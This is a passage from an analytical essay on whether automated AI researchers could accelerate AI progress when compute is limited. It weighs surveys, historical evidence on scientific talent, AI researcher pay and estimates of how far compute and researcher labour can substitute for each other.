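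Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a larger survey from late 2025. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The published highlights cover subjects such as benchmarks, hiring and data centres, but not what researchers could do with fixed compute. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers about the value they gain from current AI tools, which is also a different question.

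Compute came up as a possible limit on the path to automated AI research in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, and data came up in five. Some participants saw the compute limit as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

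These counts are a rough guide to opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field and colleagues also asked what might hold back the automation of research, whereas Forethought's five interviewees assumed full automation and considered what would limit progress afterwards. A researcher could, without contradiction, name taste as the obstacle to automation and compute as the limit afterwards.

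The question was still open by September 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute "mixed". The 22 authors include Davidson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and they want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much limited compute holds back their research.

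Chan and colleagues also reverse the thought experiment, as Greenblatt did with SlowCorp. They expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast, but they do not estimate by how much. If progress falls by a quarter each time the number of researchers halves, as the answers to AI Impacts suggest, a tenth of the researchers would make about 38% as much progress. That is almost the same as the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a company with all its researchers and a tenth of its compute.

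## What talent has been worth in other sciences

AI researchers' estimates of what better colleagues would contribute are guesses about hypothetical companies. Older sciences offer firmer evidence of what talent was worth. They have records of who produced what, and economists have found a few cases where politics or sudden death removed able people from a field. Most of this evidence, though, comes from fields where equipment cost far less than it does in AI.

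### How unequal scientists' output is

In 1926 the American mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists in an index covering 1907 to 1916, and the contributions of physicists in a set of historical tables. According to *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977), he found that about 60% of contributors had made a single contribution, and that the number who had made n was about 1/n² of the number who had made one. For every hundred authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If nobody writes more than a hundred papers, this rule implies that the 6% of authors with at least ten papers write about 45% of the total.

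William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. He explained this by supposing that a paper needs several skills and that multiplying them together gives a researcher's output. He listed eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

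Half of that list is about getting a paper into print, which matters less inside an AI company. If we count only the first four skills, someone 50% better at each would be about 5 times as productive (1.5⁴). That is close to the 6.25-fold gap in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, so a gap of that size doesn't require exceptional ability in any one skill.

The product also explains why many researchers produce almost nothing, since one very weak skill makes the whole product small. The physicist Clarence Zener developed a way to infer the number of independent factors from the shape of the distribution. In Zener's (1968) example, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction of them wrote a large part of the papers.

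Shockley's formula does not include equipment. It lets output grow without limit as skills improve, so it assumes there is no bottleneck of the kind Benjamin Jones describes. The formula may explain well why two people with similar laboratories produce such different amounts, but still be a poor guide to what happens when everybody improves and the laboratories stay the same.

### Why unequal output overstates unequal ability

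Successful scientists attract money, students and invitations to collaborate, all of which help them publish more. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

Early luck can produce something very like Lotka's pattern, in which the number of authors with n papers falls off as 1/n², even among scientists of identical ability. Suppose that a few newcomers keep entering a field, and that an existing author's chance of writing the next paper is proportional to the number they have already written. In the long run, the share of authors with n papers approaches 1/(n(n+1)), so half write one paper, a sixth write two and a twelfth write three. At higher numbers, the share falls off as 1/n². Real scientists do differ in ability, but we can't work out by how much from the distribution of papers alone.

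One remedy is to measure talent before careers begin. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems for up to 42 points. They traced the 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000 and recorded who earned a doctorate in mathematics, what they published and how often others cited it.

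Higher scorers did better on every measure, and points on the hardest problems were especially good predictors. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. These people were already good at sixteen or eighteen without a large grant or a famous laboratory, though excellent teaching may have helped. Agarwal and Gaule take no view on how much of their ability was innate.

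Gold medallists could be fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal with far less than fifty times the ability. Suppose that winning takes ability four standard deviations above the average for graduates of top-ten doctoral programmes, and that gold medallists are on average one standard deviation better than those graduates. If ability follows a bell curve, gold medallists are then 43 times as likely to reach the bar. In the AI Futures model of research taste, one standard deviation makes a researcher only about 1.5 times as good. Comparisons at the top of a field exaggerate differences in ability in this way, and this one also depends on few cases, because only about ten of the contestants won a Fields Medal.

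The Olympiad data also show that equally talented people can achieve very different amounts depending on their circumstances, even in mathematics, which requires hardly any equipment. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer mathematics papers than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule roughly estimate that closing the gaps between countries would have raised the contestants' total papers by 10% and citations by 17%. Part of the gap exists because talented people in poorer countries leave mathematics more often, so these figures do not measure how much less a working mathematician achieves with fewer resources.

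### Losing people and losing buildings

The best historical comparison between the value of scientists and the value of equipment comes from Germany. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many people and few buildings, and others the reverse, for reasons that had little to do with how well their research was going.

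*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) separately estimates how dismissals of scientists and bombing of facilities affected departments' output. Losing 10% of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its physical capital. Only the dismissals did lasting damage. Losing star scientists was particularly harmful.

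In the constant-elasticity formula, small changes in labour and capital have effects in the ratio (1−α) to α. Waldinger's ratio of 4 to 1 therefore implies a weight of 0.2 for equipment. Even with the sceptics' ρ of −0.4, better or more numerous researchers could then raise the pace to at most about 56 times its starting level, compared with 5.7 times when the weights are equal.

A weight of 0.2 is probably too low even for German science in the 1930s. The dismissed scientists included many of the country's most eminent, so a department that lost 10% of its people often lost more than 10% of its talent. But a bomb that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings did not necessarily destroy 10% of its useful equipment. Staff could move instruments or share a colleague's laboratory, and mathematicians could work almost anywhere.

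The damage from the dismissals lasted longer because a government with enough money can replace a building in a few years, whereas a department that has lost its best people struggles to attract others as good. This makes talent the better long-term investment for a university. But the dispute about AI is over what researchers could do if their compute stayed limited, so the relevant comparison is the short-run one, before lost buildings are replaced.

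Accidents in modern laboratories suggest that equipment now matters more. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. The study found that scientists who lost specialised equipment suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output. Scientists may spend years building and adjusting such equipment, so money alone does not replace it quickly.

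AI chips are interchangeable, like the German buildings, so a team that lost its own could carry on with somebody else's. But if the total supply is fixed, chips are also like the specialised instruments, because there are no spares. A company that lost a tenth of its chips would have to do without them until the shortage ended.

### When a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. The dismissals Waldinger studied removed whole groups of scientists at once, but these deaths removed one at a time, which makes it possible to see how much a single scientist mattered to colleagues who kept their own laboratories. The 112 came from an elite of about 10,000, roughly the top 5% of the profession by measures such as citations, grants, patents and prizes.

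The economists followed 5,267 pairs of a star scientist who died and a coauthor on a medical faculty. They matched each coauthor with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator had not died, and weighted every paper by how often researchers cited its journal. After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8%. Grief is unlikely to explain the decline, because it became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of recovery.

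A star had 47 such coauthors on average, so a 5 to 8% fall in their output equals the whole output of between two and four average coauthors. A company that judged a star by personal output alone would miss this contribution.

Azoulay and colleagues found that coauthors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost the most, about 12% of their output. Losses were also larger when the star's work was highly cited. Coauthors who had only ever appeared in the middle of the author list, a sign of a slight connection, apparently lost nothing. Former trainees and people at the star's institution lost no more than others. Losses were no greater when the star was close to the committees that award federal grants or controlled large grants, whereas they should have been greater if stars mainly helped coauthors to get money.

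The coauthors therefore seem to have depended on the star's ideas. They still had their own staff, grants and equipment, but got less out of them once the ideas stopped. This fits better with a model in which researcher quality multiplies what other inputs produce than with one in which a brilliant researcher is simply worth several ordinary ones. The evidence is indirect, however, and *Superstar Extinction* could not rule out that stars had helped in ways the data did not record, such as by influencing journal editors.

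The field as a whole coped much better than the coauthors did. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, this time including deaths after long illness. They divided the stars' work into 3,076 narrow subfields by the papers' subject matter rather than by citations or friendships. They then compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars had lived.

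In the affected subfields, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had previously written only about 11% of the papers, the total still rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish firmly from no change. The total excludes the star's own papers, which stopped.

The new work came largely from people who had been working in other fields, drew on a different literature, and was disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The economists found little sign that living stars had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and most of the new entrants went into fields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's closest collaborators still controlled funding or publication, or where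 the field was tightly knit.

So a star can be very valuable to colleagues and still be partly replaceable in the progress of the field. The newcomers who filled the gap would presumably have written papers elsewhere, and that work was lost. Even so, the best scientists' share of a field's discoveries overstates how much slower the field would be without them, because others would have made some of those discoveries a little later, or a different and perhaps equally good line of work would have taken their place.

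A company staffed by copies of one excellent AI researcher would have no such outsiders. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimates to account for this loss of diversity. The evidence from the subfields gives some support for doing so, because fresh ideas there came from people who did not share the leader's background.

### The contribution of ordinary scientists

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset believed that experimental science had advanced largely through "the work of men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (quoted in The Spectator, 1972). On this view, leading scientists depend on many modest results by others. If a handful of people instead make most of the progress, the size of the rest of the profession hardly matters.

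The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested José Ortega y Gasset's idea that average scientists contribute substantially to scientific progress by looking at which papers physicists cited. *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) reports that relatively few physicists produced the work on which later discoveries built, and that even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. The Spectator's correspondent thought the Coles had demolished Ortega's idea.

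Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with papers published in 2003 across several branches of science. They found that highly cited papers refer more often to earlier highly cited work than less cited papers do. This is what we would expect if progress depends on giants, as Newton's remark suggests. If Ortega was right, both groups should refer equally often to work of middling impact.

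Citations are biased evidence here, because authors tend to cite the well-known paper on a subject and leave out the routine measurements, failed attempts and careful checking that made it possible. The Matthew effect applies to citations as much as to grants. A better test would be to see what happens when ordinary scientists are removed, as *Superstar Extinction* did for stars by studying their deaths. It infers that the deaths of "humdrum" coauthors would have had smaller effects, because the deaths of less cited stars did, but it did not study any deaths of such coauthors.

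Ordinary scientists could also matter because nobody can reliably identify a great scientist in advance. The best of 10,000 researchers is likely to be better than the best of 1,000, but a society has to train all 10,000 to get that person.

Neither reason for having many ordinary researchers applies in the same way to AI systems. If routine work is essential, a company can run more copies of a system to do it. Once the company has found one system with excellent judgement, it can copy that one without training thousands of others. So even if Ortega is right about universities, that is little reason to think AI companies will depend on large numbers of ordinary people.

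### Counting researchers by skill

To compare research effort across decades, growth economists have to combine the quality and number of researchers in a single figure. In their standard model, the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, usually between 0 and 1. A λ below 1 represents the parallelisation penalty.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates the "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. This weights researchers by how much they are paid, whereas a headcount would count a new graduate and a Nobel laureate equally. If that wage is $150,000, a laboratory that spends $30 million on staff has 200 effective researchers, whether it employs 200 people at that wage or 50 people at four times as much.

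The method assumes that someone who earns four times as much contributes four times as much. If so, it accounts for the possibility that research was disappointing because the profession took in weaker people as it grew. Bloom and his coauthors found that ideas were getting harder to find even after this adjustment. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, took more than 18 times as many effective researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Agarwal and Gaule treat this decline in research productivity as a reason to study who becomes a researcher.

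The adjustment counts better researchers as if they were more researchers, so it applies the parallelisation penalty to both. With λ at 0.5, making every researcher ten times as good raises output only 3.2 times, the same as hiring ten times as many people. But the penalty reflects duplicated work and the effort of coordination, and better researchers in the same number of posts do not add to either. If the penalty does not apply to quality at all, the same improvement raises output tenfold.

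If λ is 0.5, a company would need 6.25 times as many staff of the same ability to match Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2.5-fold gain from better staff, even if it had enough compute for all of them.

The other difficulty is that research spending includes instruments and materials as well as salaries, so dividing it by a wage counts equipment as researchers too. An AI company that spent $100 million on staff and $200 million on compute would have 2,000 effective researchers at a wage of $150,000, and two thirds of that number would come from compute. This matters little when equipment is a small and steady part of the cost. In AI research it hides the distinction between talent and compute, so a record of how effective researchers have raised productivity cannot show what better people would do with fixed compute.

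### When equipment is most of the cost

Historical evidence about talent comes mainly from mathematics, life-science laboratories and German university departments of the 1930s. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their findings to "big science", such as particle physics, where researchers must work in one or a few large teams because they depend on a few very expensive machines. In this respect, research at the leading AI companies is more like particle physics than like research in a typical medical laboratory.

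How much this matters depends on what better researchers improve. The table shows how a tenfold rise in researcher quality would change the pace of research under three weights on equipment. The weight of 0.2 comes from Waldinger's figures, 0.5 is Davidson's assumption for AI, and two thirds is Ho and Whitfill's guess from AI companies' spending.

| Weight on equipment | Quality as labour, ρ = 0 | Quality as labour, ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling, ρ = −0.4 | Quality multiplies whole output |
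|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 56 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.67 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 10 |

If better researchers only supply more labour, talent is worth much less in AI than it was in German universities, even if compute puts no ceiling on output. In that case, applying Waldinger's result to AI without adjusting for the cost of equipment would overstate the gain about threefold. If researcher quality multiplies the whole output, the cost of equipment doesn't affect the gain.

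When star scientists died, the output of each coauthor fell by at most about a tenth. This gives some reason to think that good ideas raise what others get from their equipment, but each coauthor had lost only one collaborator among many. It would be reckless to infer that tenfold better researchers would get ten times as much from the same chips. Talent can matter enormously in mathematics, but mathematics needs no equipment, so it can't show whether talent makes up for a lack of it.

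Expensive equipment can also make judgement more valuable, because each decision commits more resources. Greenblatt's NormalCorp has 2,500 chips for each researcher or engineer. Someone whose choices made that share 10% more productive would be worth 250 extra chips to the company, apart from any code they wrote. In a field that needs little equipment, the same improvement in judgement would mainly save some of the researcher's own time.

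## What the pay of AI researchers shows

A few AI researchers earn more than ten times as much as their colleagues. People who think researcher quality matters greatly cite this as evidence, because companies should be willing to pay a great deal for good judgement if it is worth hundreds of chips. But a large gap in pay can come from a small gap in ability.

### What companies pay

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for most researchers at the leading companies and over $30 million for a few "superstars". These figures are rough, and the highest comes from news reports.

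Company averages are consistent with the middle figure. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in one quarter, as Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That is $107,000 per worker a month, or about $1.3 million a year. Both averages include employees who do no research.

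Meta's offer to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a startup, is the best documented of the very large offers. Meta first offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* reports that he declined, and that Meta doubled the offer to as much as $250 million after he met Mark Zuckerberg. That is up to $62.5 million a year, compared with the $17.1 million that the median chief executive of an S&P company earned in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

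Fortune (2025) reports a pay package of over $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, and a median of about $400,000 a year for Meta's research scientists. Deitke's annual package is about 150 times that median, or about 50 times if stock and bonuses triple the median scientist's pay.

Other well-known pay figures are less reliable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive told employees that $100 million was some recruits' total compensation, according to a Wired report cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer* reports that Meta called a reported $1.5 billion offer to Andrew Tulloch "inaccurate and ridiculous".

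Chinese companies pay less, but their pay is also very unequal. The Chinese news report *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (华尔街见闻, 2026) describes annual packages of over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) for a few people on each company's model team and 2 to 3 million yuan for ordinary researchers. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) puts the top packages at only 20 million yuan.

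### Rosen's model of superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can lead to large differences in pay. His explanation applies only when one person's work can serve a large market and several less talented people cannot together replace the best one. Both conditions hold for singers but not for plumbers. In American pay data cited by Epoch AI, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median actor's pay, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times the median for truck drivers.

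An AI researcher's value can grow with the employer's compute, much as it would with the size of a market. Someone who makes a billion dollars of compute 2% more productive is worth $20 million a year. The same person is worth $2 million at a company with $100 million of compute and $200 million at one with $10 billion.

How much of that value the researcher receives depends on who else is bidding. Suppose three companies of different sizes each hire one researcher, and the least able researcher earns $1 million. The best researcher goes to the company with the most compute, because the same percentage gain is worth most there. The second-best must earn at least $0.5 million more than the third, or the smallest company would outbid the middle one. The middle company would pay at most $5 million more for the second-best than for the third. By the same reasoning, the best researcher earns between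 $5 million and $50 million more than the second-best.

| Researcher | Gain in productivity of compute | Employer's annual spending on compute | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Second | 1.5% | $1 billion | $1.5 million to $6 million |
| Best | 2% | $10 billion | $6.5 million to $56 million |

The best researcher gets only about 1% more out of a given amount of compute than the third-best, but earns at least 6.5 times as much. If every company's compute grew tenfold, the differences in pay would also grow tenfold, even if the researchers stayed the same. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of MIT economics lectures, Autor (2026) makes the general point that wages need not be proportional to skill when output depends on the capital a worker is paired with.

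The table also relies on Rosen's second condition. If two researchers who each add 1% could together add 2%, the largest company could hire both for $2 million and would pay no more than that for the best researcher.

American pay records fit the idea that the employer's resources matter. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to census data on their earnings. Inflation-adjusted earnings at the top 1% level rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The ability of industry's best researchers is unlikely to have more than tripled in that time while that of the best academics rose by less than a third, although companies did attract some of the strongest academics.

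Akcigit and colleagues also found that when researchers left universities for industry, their earnings rose 63% relative to those of similar academics who changed jobs within academia. Changing employers presumably did not make them better researchers. Some of the rise may have compensated them for lost academic freedom, since they published 65% fewer papers per year after the move.

Pay can also differ for reasons unrelated to present ability. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that at least 400 of the company's early hires will be worth $100 million or more. Their wealth depends heavily on when they joined and on the share price since then. Anthropic's seven founders are unlikely to all be equally good at research, but they hold almost equal stakes under a policy of internal pay parity, according to Gerut (2026) in *Anthropic’s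 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*.

Some economists doubt that stars need to be more talented than their rivals. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disagrees with Rosen about this in the case of artists. An audience may prefer a singer because other people already know the songs, so one of several equally talented singers can become the star by luck. AI companies can judge researchers more closely than the public judges singers, but they may still offer a researcher more for having worked on a famous model than that person's contribution justifies.

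### Taste, secrets and the race between companies

Epoch AI thinks AI researchers meet both of Rosen's conditions. One improvement to a model can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users. Compute also limits the number of large experiments, so a company cannot make up for weaker judgement by hiring more people to test everything.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher draws useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they find the same two insights. The superstar is only 1.5 times as good but provides an insight the company cannot otherwise get.

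The example also shows why the pay of one superstar is a poor basis for estimating the value of many. The first superstar raises the number of insights from two to three. A second with the same taste would find the same three and add nothing. Even if the first is worth $50 million, a company staffed entirely by such people could be only 1.5 times as productive as one with none.

High pay has other possible explanations, and Epoch AI accepts that several probably contribute. One is that top researchers may know the results of expensive experiments that their new employer has not run. 华尔街见闻 calls this "buying the recipe", meaning the model sizes, data mixtures and training tricks that a rival found by trial and error. It cites a researcher who helped build Zhipu's models and then moved to Moonshot, where he contributed mainly to training for coding agents, a strength of Zhipu's.

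If companies pay researchers mainly for recipes, they are buying the results of compute that somebody else already used. This saves the buyer compute only until it catches up. The explanation fits someone who ran a rival's main project better than it fits Deitke, who came to Meta from a small startup.

A famous recruit may also bring others. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to attract its head, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team, though the money also bought a stake in the business. But a company can lose researchers as fast as it hires them. Meta took on 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures quoted by the Chinese commentator 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*.

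宁明亮 argues that companies base their bids on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. The extra pay therefore goes to whichever job is currently the narrowest bottleneck, and would disappear if the bottleneck moved, even if the person were just as able. Epoch AI also thinks the race between companies raises pay. If winning is worth a trillion dollars, a hire who raises a company's chance of winning by one in ten thousand is worth $100 million to that company. The industry as a whole may gain far less, because much of that increase comes from lowering other companies' chances.

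These explanations lead to different predictions about pay, and about what would happen if AI gave a company as many researchers of this kind as it wanted.

| Explanation of high pay | Finding that would support it | Gain from many such researchers with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Better taste | Their experiments succeed more often than colleagues' with equal compute, even years after they change employers | Possibly large |
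| Knowledge of rivals' methods | The premium is small for equally able people from elsewhere, and fades as the methods spread | A single round of catching up |
| Attracting other recruits | People who had refused to join accept after the hire | Little, since AI systems do not need recruiting |
| Scale | The same person's pay rises and falls with the employer's compute or number of users | Small if differences in ability are small |
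| Race between companies | Premiums fall when rivals merge or drop out, with the same compute and staff | Little for the industry as a whole |

The 63% pay rise for researchers who move to industry supports the scale explanation but does not rule out the others. Telling the explanations apart would require records of which experiments each researcher chose, how much compute they used and what the results were. Companies have these records but do not publish them. Many of the best-paid researchers also manage teams, so their pay partly reflects skill at managing people.

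Epoch AI notes that if a hundredfold gap in pay reflected a hundredfold gap in quality, imitating a top researcher would speed up research far more than imitating an average one. If the superstar effect explains much of the pay gap, the difference in quality could be much smaller. A thirtyfold or hundredfold pay gap is compatible with the 6.25-fold difference in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, but also with a difference of only 1.5 times.

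### High pay as a sign of complementarity

In the example of the 2% improvement, the researcher is worth $20 million because the company has a lot of compute. If the company had a tenth as many chips, the same researcher would be worth $2 million. Talent and compute are complementary in the sense that each makes the other more valuable. High pay at companies with enormous computing budgets is therefore not evidence that talented people could do without the compute.

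Pay that rises with compute rules out perfect substitution between researchers and compute, but it is not evidence of a strict compute limit. More compute can make labour more valuable whether the elasticity of substitution between them is above or below 1. With equal weights in the constant-elasticity formula, a tenfold increase in compute makes an extra unit of labour 2.1 times as valuable if the elasticity is 2, 3.2 times if it is 1, and 3.5 times if it is 0.7. It is therefore hard to tell the sceptics' elasticity from Davidson's using pay.

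A huge salary doesn't have to mean a large effect on research either. Ng (2025), in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, argues that such pay makes financial sense compared with the $66 billion to $72 billion that Meta planned to spend that year on data centres and other capital. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is about 0.09% of that budget. If only a tenth of the spending supported work he could influence, he would need to make that work about 0.9% more productive to justify his pay. Pay gives only a rough minimum for what an employer expects to gain, so he may be worth much more to Meta. The employer may also be wrong about the gain.

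Some companies now spend much more on compute than on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied research at Nvidia, said of his team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", as quoted by R&D World. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments and that its payments to a single supplier, SpaceX, could reach $3.1 billion a month. That is more than five times the monthly staff bill implied by Kabir's figures, though much of this compute will serve customers rather than run experiments.

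Ng describes using a spreadsheet a decade ago to divide a budget between staff and chips. The spreadsheet estimated the output of different numbers of each. If a company has found that its best split is $1 billion for research staff and $2 billion for experiment compute, the constant-elasticity formula implies that 1% more labour would raise the pace of research by about a third of a per cent.

That figure is the same whether ρ is −0.4 or 0, so we can't tell from the budget which value is right. But with a hundred times the labour and the same compute, research would be 2.3 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 4.6 times as fast if it is 0. Statistical studies estimate ρ by comparing how companies respond to changes in wages and the price of compute.

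Hiring decisions are even weaker evidence about the value of better researchers than about the value of more researchers because, as Greenblatt points out, companies cannot buy a much better staff by paying more. At most, a company can outbid a rival for one exceptional person, who then joins thousands of colleagues of mixed ability. The winning bid depends on what that person adds to the existing staff and chips and on how much a rival would pay, not on what the company could do if all the others were just as good.

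## What the spending of AI companies shows about substitution

Over the past decade, AI researchers' pay has risen while the price of compute has fallen. How far companies shifted towards compute in response provides evidence about the elasticity of substitution that a single year's budget cannot.

### Reading an elasticity from prices

Suppose a company spends $100 million on researchers and $100 million on compute, and the price of compute then halves while researchers' pay stays the same. If the elasticity is 1, the company doubles its compute per researcher and still splits its spending equally. If the elasticity is 2, it quadruples its compute per researcher and spends twice as much on compute as on researchers. If the elasticity is 0.5, it buys 41% more compute per researcher and spends 71 cents on compute for every dollar on researchers. So if the share of spending that goes to compute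 rises when compute gets cheaper, that suggests compute and researchers are substitutes, and if it falls, that suggests they are complements.

This reasoning assumes that a company adjusts its inputs until the last dollar spent on either brings the same gain. Applied to the constant-elasticity formula, that assumption gives a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, w is their pay, r is the price of a unit of compute, and σ is the elasticity. The constant depends on compute's weight in the formula. With several years of data on K, L, w and r, a researcher can fit the line and read σ from its slope.

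### Four companies from 2014 to 2024

The first attempt to do this for AI research was Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data up to 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Companies publish little of the data the equation requires, so every quantity involved some guesswork.

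| Quantity | Main source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from the data firm PitchBook | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models | A year without a major model uses as much as the year before |
| Research compute | A news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024 | Always a third of training compute |
| Pay | Accounts of DeepMind and, for 2016 to 2018, OpenAI; otherwise job adverts and salary websites | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
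| Price of compute | Rental prices of chips, adjusted for speed | Each company used the chips that seemed likely for that year |

Errors alter the slope of the line if they change over time, but not if they stay constant. If research compute were always a fifth of training compute instead of a third, the line would shift but its slope would stay the same.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They gave each company its own constant, so the slope reflects changes within companies rather than lasting differences between them. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after they simulated mistakes in the data. The larger standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity is 2.58, ten times the labour would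 make research 4.6 times as fast, a hundred times would make it 35 times as fast, and compute would set no upper limit on its speed.

Another estimate replaced total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its main training runs. The elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 allowing for mistakes in the data. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is close enough to zero that chance could explain it. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more experiments. The 95% range extends up to about 0.7, so it just includes the value that sceptics take from manufacturing.

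In Whitfill and Wu's model of self-improving AI, a growing number of AI researchers can keep raising research effort with fixed compute if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps effort, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that a human team of constant size would also make accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible.

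That conclusion assumes compute is measured in physical chips. If a better algorithm reduced the compute needed for AI researchers and for useful experiments by the same proportion, both inputs would grow together and the elasticity of substitution between them would no longer matter. This argument fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because better algorithms do not increase their number.

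### Why the two estimates disagree

Both estimates come from the same spending. If pay stays constant while the price of compute falls tenfold and a company's research compute per employee rises a hundredfold, the elasticity of substitution is 2, because 100 is 10 squared.

Now suppose that the company's main training run also grew a hundredfold. Each near-frontier experiment then needs a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the old price, so it costs ten times as much. The company can still run as many of these experiments per employee as before. Their price has risen tenfold and the company has not cut back, which implies an elasticity of zero.

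In both accounts, the company spends ten times as much on compute per employee. If the useful input is compute, the company bought far more of it after it had become cheap, whereas if the useful input is near-frontier experiments, the company paid far more for them because it could not do without them.

Whitfill and Wu give one piece of evidence against the first account, though it is weaker than it looks. If total compute were the right input, the estimate should have stayed near 2.58 when they added training compute to the regression, but it fell to −0.10. However, they estimate research compute as a third of training compute, so any error in their training compute figure appears on both sides of the equation and could move the estimate even if the first account were correct.

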